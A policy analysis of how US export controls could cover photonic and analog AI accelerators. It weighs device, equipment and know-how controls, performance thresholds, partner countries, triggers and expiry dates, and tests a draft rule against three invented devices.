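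Progress is also harder to measure for AI accelerators than for quantum computers. Qubit counts and gate error rates give a rough idea of how good a quantum computer is, but an AI accelerator's speed has to be judged together with its accuracy and the range of jobs it can do. The Tsinghua researchers claimed that ACCEL was 3,000 times as fast as a leading graphics processor at certain vision tasks. But ACCEL can't run most of the programs that the graphics processor can, so the result doesn't show that it could replace the processor in a data center.

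However, the comparison with existing chips makes a control easier to justify. If a photonic accelerator can do the same work as a chip that already needs a license, BIS can give the same reasons for controlling it. With quantum computers, BIS had to forecast what they might do for an army. It had the same problem with brain-computer interfaces, which officials thought might eventually give foreign militaries an advantage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023). BIS later withdrew its planned rule on the interfaces.

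Existing chips also set a minimum standard for what is worth controlling. A photonic accelerator that is slower and more expensive than anything a Chinese company can already buy or make adds little to China's capabilities. Many of today's designs may never meet that standard, because conventional chips keep improving too.

### Device, equipment or know-how

A control on finished devices would be the easiest to align with the existing chip rules and would affect very few sales while the devices are immature, but it would do the least to protect know-how. A control on production equipment would protect more if the equipment were scarce, as with GAAFET etching tools, but manufacturers can make many photonic chips with the same ordinary tools they use for telecom parts.

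That leaves know-how. The GAAFET entry is a poor model for this hardware because it covers only what happens in a wafer plant. If an old plant can make the chip, the valuable secrets are more likely to be in the chip's design, the methods for correcting noise and drift, and the software that divides a neural network between optical and electronic parts. A useful entry would cover those secrets when they are needed to reach a stated level of performance, but would exclude general knowledge of silicon photonics.

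The entry would have to come before companies take the knowledge abroad. CSIS described Lightelligence as a US-based company with Chinese funding. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lightelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University were backing a new photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai. Nothing suggests that Lightelligence broke any rule, but a control adopted now could hardly recover what its engineers already know.

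Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, reports the laboratory's director as saying that researchers must still overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips can reach their theoretical performance. So there may still be know-how worth protecting, although Chinese researchers could discover it themselves.

### Setting a threshold

An imperfect threshold for AI chips can still be useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the October 2023 version of 3A090 covered the relevant chips well enough that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. But *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found that a few CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, already met the limits, and predicted that the share of CPUs meeting them would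 rise. An AI-chip threshold that fits today's products can therefore become too broad in a few years even if its wording stays the same.

Analog hardware poses an extra problem because noise limits its accuracy, and the noise can change with speed, temperature and laser power. BIS avoided this in 2022 by treating every analog operation as an 8-bit one. This fixed multiplier is crude, but it lets an exporter calculate a score from a datasheet and a customs officer check it. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* presents the 2022 limits as an attempt to cover the whole industry, not only companies such as Nvidia and AMD.

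BIS could instead test what a device does, for example how quickly it runs a standard neural network at a stated accuracy. This would work for digital, analog and photonic chips. Evans (2019) recommended a similar approach in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, which was to identify worrying capabilities before looking for the technologies that provide them. However, BIS would have to keep replacing the standard network because AI models change quickly, and designers could tune a chip to do badly on it.

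The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took another approach in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which bases a license requirement on how much computing power a data center supplies to certain foreign companies. The requirement applies even if the data center starts supplying them after it has received the chips. A similar rule for alternative hardware could leave laboratories alone, but BIS would still have to define how much computing power an analog chip provides.

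### Which countries must join

A photonics control would need a different group of partners from the quantum controls. Germany matters to both, since Q.ANT is German. Taiwan matters much more for photonics because it is part of the optical supply chain Yang describes, but it wasn't in the December 2024 table of partner countries.

Wolf argues that allies need wider legal powers, more staff and closer coordination to make controls outside the regimes work well. The EU has since added such items to its common list, though a year after the American rule.

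Evans estimated that up to four years could pass between identifying a technology and getting other countries to control it, so he wanted the United States to control only technologies it could be sure of keeping to itself for that long. Almost no photonic accelerator technology meets that standard today, because companies and laboratories in Germany and China are also working on it. The standard may be too strict if partner countries are willing to act together from the start, as they were with quantum computers.

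The 2020 entry for geospatial software is the only unilateral US control on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) current list of Section 1758 controls. BIS now counts it under that section, although it used other powers at the time. The US government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement but did not get consensus. Even a successful multilateral control can be slow. BIS asked about automated peptide synthesizers in September 2022 and controlled them through the Australia Group in December 2024, 27 months later.

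### Foreign researchers

SPIE asked BIS in 2019 to let foreign members of existing research teams continue their work, or else to speed up their licenses and process them in bulk. BIS later went further for quantum computing. Its general license also covers new employees, though it requires reports. For GAAFETs, BIS protected only people already employed when the rule appeared.

The quantum version makes more sense for photonic and analog accelerators while they are immature. Start-ups are still choosing between designs, and a company that has to wait months for permission to hire an engineer may lose that person to a foreign rival. Once a design competes with commercial chips, BIS would have more reason to switch to the GAAFET version, because a new employee could then take home the secrets of a finished product rather than an experimental one.

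Switching would create a deadline, and companies that saw it coming could hire ahead of it. Those employees would still appear in the reports, which would limit the harm. A more serious problem is that researchers from China may avoid a field where they expect to become unemployable.

### What should start the control

BIS could tie the control to an event instead of a date, such as a demonstrated training run. Small errors can build up over the many steps of training, so a successful run would be strong evidence that the hardware is accurate. The run would have to be large, because training a tiny network on a photonic chip proves little about the models that worry officials.

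However, some valuable hardware may never be used for training. The November 2026 rule also covers chips that only run advanced models, and many analog chips are built to do that. A company could also keep a successful training run secret. If the run instead took place in China, BIS would have little know-how left to protect, though a control on devices might still limit how many China could buy.

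If a foundry offered to make a new kind of chip for any customer, that would show that the process no longer depends on a few experts. Foundries already offer silicon photonics this way, because the telecom industry needs the same kind of manufacturing. Such an offer would be a more useful trigger for controls on a new type of analog memory cell that foundries don't yet offer.

The first volume order comes last among these events, but it is the best sign that a device can compete, because a customer has compared it with ordinary chips and paid for it. Officials should ignore orders from research centers, which may buy an unusual machine just to study it, and be cautious about orders from niche buyers. Samsung's first GAAFET chips, for example, went into cryptocurrency mining machines. BIS could set the minimum order size at 12 million TPP, the threshold it already uses for remote access.

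A published demonstration could trigger the reporting requirement, and a large commercial order could trigger the license requirement. Two triggers would work better than one because companies would know what to expect, and BIS would have records of who knew what before the stricter rules began.

### What should end it

Evans recommended that every early control have an expiry date, because the first wording usually describes a technology in general terms and officials need to revise it once they know what to measure. His example was quantum cryptography, which uses quantum effects to share secret keys. Wassenaar members began debating a control on it in 2004, and the text still had no technical limits when Evans wrote in 2019. The entry for optical computers, 4A004, has lacked technical limits for even longer.

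The temporary 0Y521 series already has a one-year limit, but controls under Section 1758 do not expire automatically. For a photonic accelerator, BIS could set a two-year limit and renew the control only after publishing a review of what foreign companies sell. The control should end early if a country outside the partner group starts selling comparable devices in quantity. One risk of an expiry date is that a busy agency could let a useful control lapse by accident.

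### A draft control and three invented devices

Suppose BIS drafts a rule that requires a license to export a photonic chip to China if the chip multiplies numbers by passing light through adjustable elements and has a score of at least 4,800, where

score = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × 8.

The threshold of 4,800 comes from 3A090, and the fixed bit length of 8 comes from the 2022 rule for analog chips. A photonic chip of this kind has a grid of adjustable elements, each holding one weight, and performs one multiply-accumulate per element for each new set of inputs. A 16-by-16 grid that receives 10 billion sets of inputs per second therefore performs 256 × 10 billion = 2.56 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, for a score of 2 × 2.56 × 8, or about 41.

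| Invented device | Grid | Sets of inputs per second | Score | License for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory chip | 16 × 16 | 10 billion | 41 | No |
| Telecom part | 64 × 64 | 100 billion | 6,554 | Yes |
| Competitive accelerator | 128 × 128 | 15 billion | 3,932 | No |

The draft treats the laboratory chip sensibly, and its threshold is above the scores of today's best published devices. Lightmatter's 2025 processor would score about 524, even if light performed all its operations.

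The telecom part is a false alarm because it can't usefully run a neural network. It separates signals that have mixed together in an optical fiber, which is mathematically a matrix multiplication, but it needs new weights only about 1,000 times per second, when the fiber warms up or bends. To run a neural network, it would have to load new weights for each of the network's many layers.

The control does not cover the accelerator because a single chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. But the company sells boards with eight of these chips, and each board has a TPP of 31,457, about 85 percent of that of Google's Ironwood, which needs a license.

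BIS could cover the device that the rule misses by adding up the scores of all the photonic chips on a board. To exclude the telecom part, it could also limit the control to devices that can replace all their weights at least a million times per second. It couldn't simply exempt parts marketed for communications, because AI data centers buy both optical links and processors, and a seller could label a processor as a communications part.

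The new condition creates another gap. A designer could use enough chips for each to hold its own share of the model's weights and never change them. This isn't practical yet for photonic chips, because a language model with 8 billion weights would need nearly 490,000 grids of 128 by 128. Analog in-memory chips store weights much more densely, and many of them work this way. BIS would therefore need a separate text for them, or the condition would exclude chips that BIS wanted to cover.

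Using the measured accuracy instead of a fixed 8 bits would also change the result. If the telecom part were accurate to only 5 bits, its score would fall to 4,096 and it wouldn't need a license. But a seller could then also lower an accelerator's score by testing it under noisy conditions.

### List now, monitor, or prepare a text

Listing the hardware now would protect know-how before more of it spreads and let CFIUS review more foreign investments in start-ups. CFIUS may not need a listing for that, because the White House wants to work with Congress to expand the committee's jurisdiction over critical technologies. Early listing also has a poor record. Officials have left 4A004 almost untouched for decades, and the geospatial software entry expired without a successor. A photonics entry written today could also burden telecom suppliers before anyone has a competitive accelerator to control.

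Monitoring would cost much less. SPIE suggested that BIS's advisory committees publish regular benchmark reports on young technologies, which would help everyone judge when a device becomes competitive. BIS could also make companies report on foreign staff and partners by copying the quantum general license. It would still have to write an entry first, because a general license can only relax an existing requirement. Reports from American companies also wouldn't show what laboratories in Shanghai are doing. Monitoring is a good way to prepare for a decision, but it doesn't stop transfers in the meantime.

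A prepared text would let BIS act quickly after a trigger. The best precedent is the control on marine toxins, which BIS finished within eight months. Partner governments could agree on the technical limits in advance, and companies could test those limits against real telecom parts, which nobody outside government had a chance to do with the American quantum rule. However, exporters could rush shipments out before the control starts. This risk matters less for devices that hardly anyone sells yet than for know-how, which a company can send abroad within hours.

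The bigger risk is that BIS does not act when the trigger occurs, since it has already let a second set of partner controls stall. A prepared text would need an official who must decide within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, whether to act, and must publicly explain any decision not to.

For photonic and analog accelerators, the best-supported option is to draft a rule while monitoring progress. The evidence that these devices can compete today is weak, but if one suddenly does, having a text ready would avoid a six-year wait for a rule. BIS could also clarify 3A090 now, without waiting for a trigger, by saying whether "digital processing units" was meant to exclude analog and photonic chips, so that a company with a fast new design doesn't have to guess.
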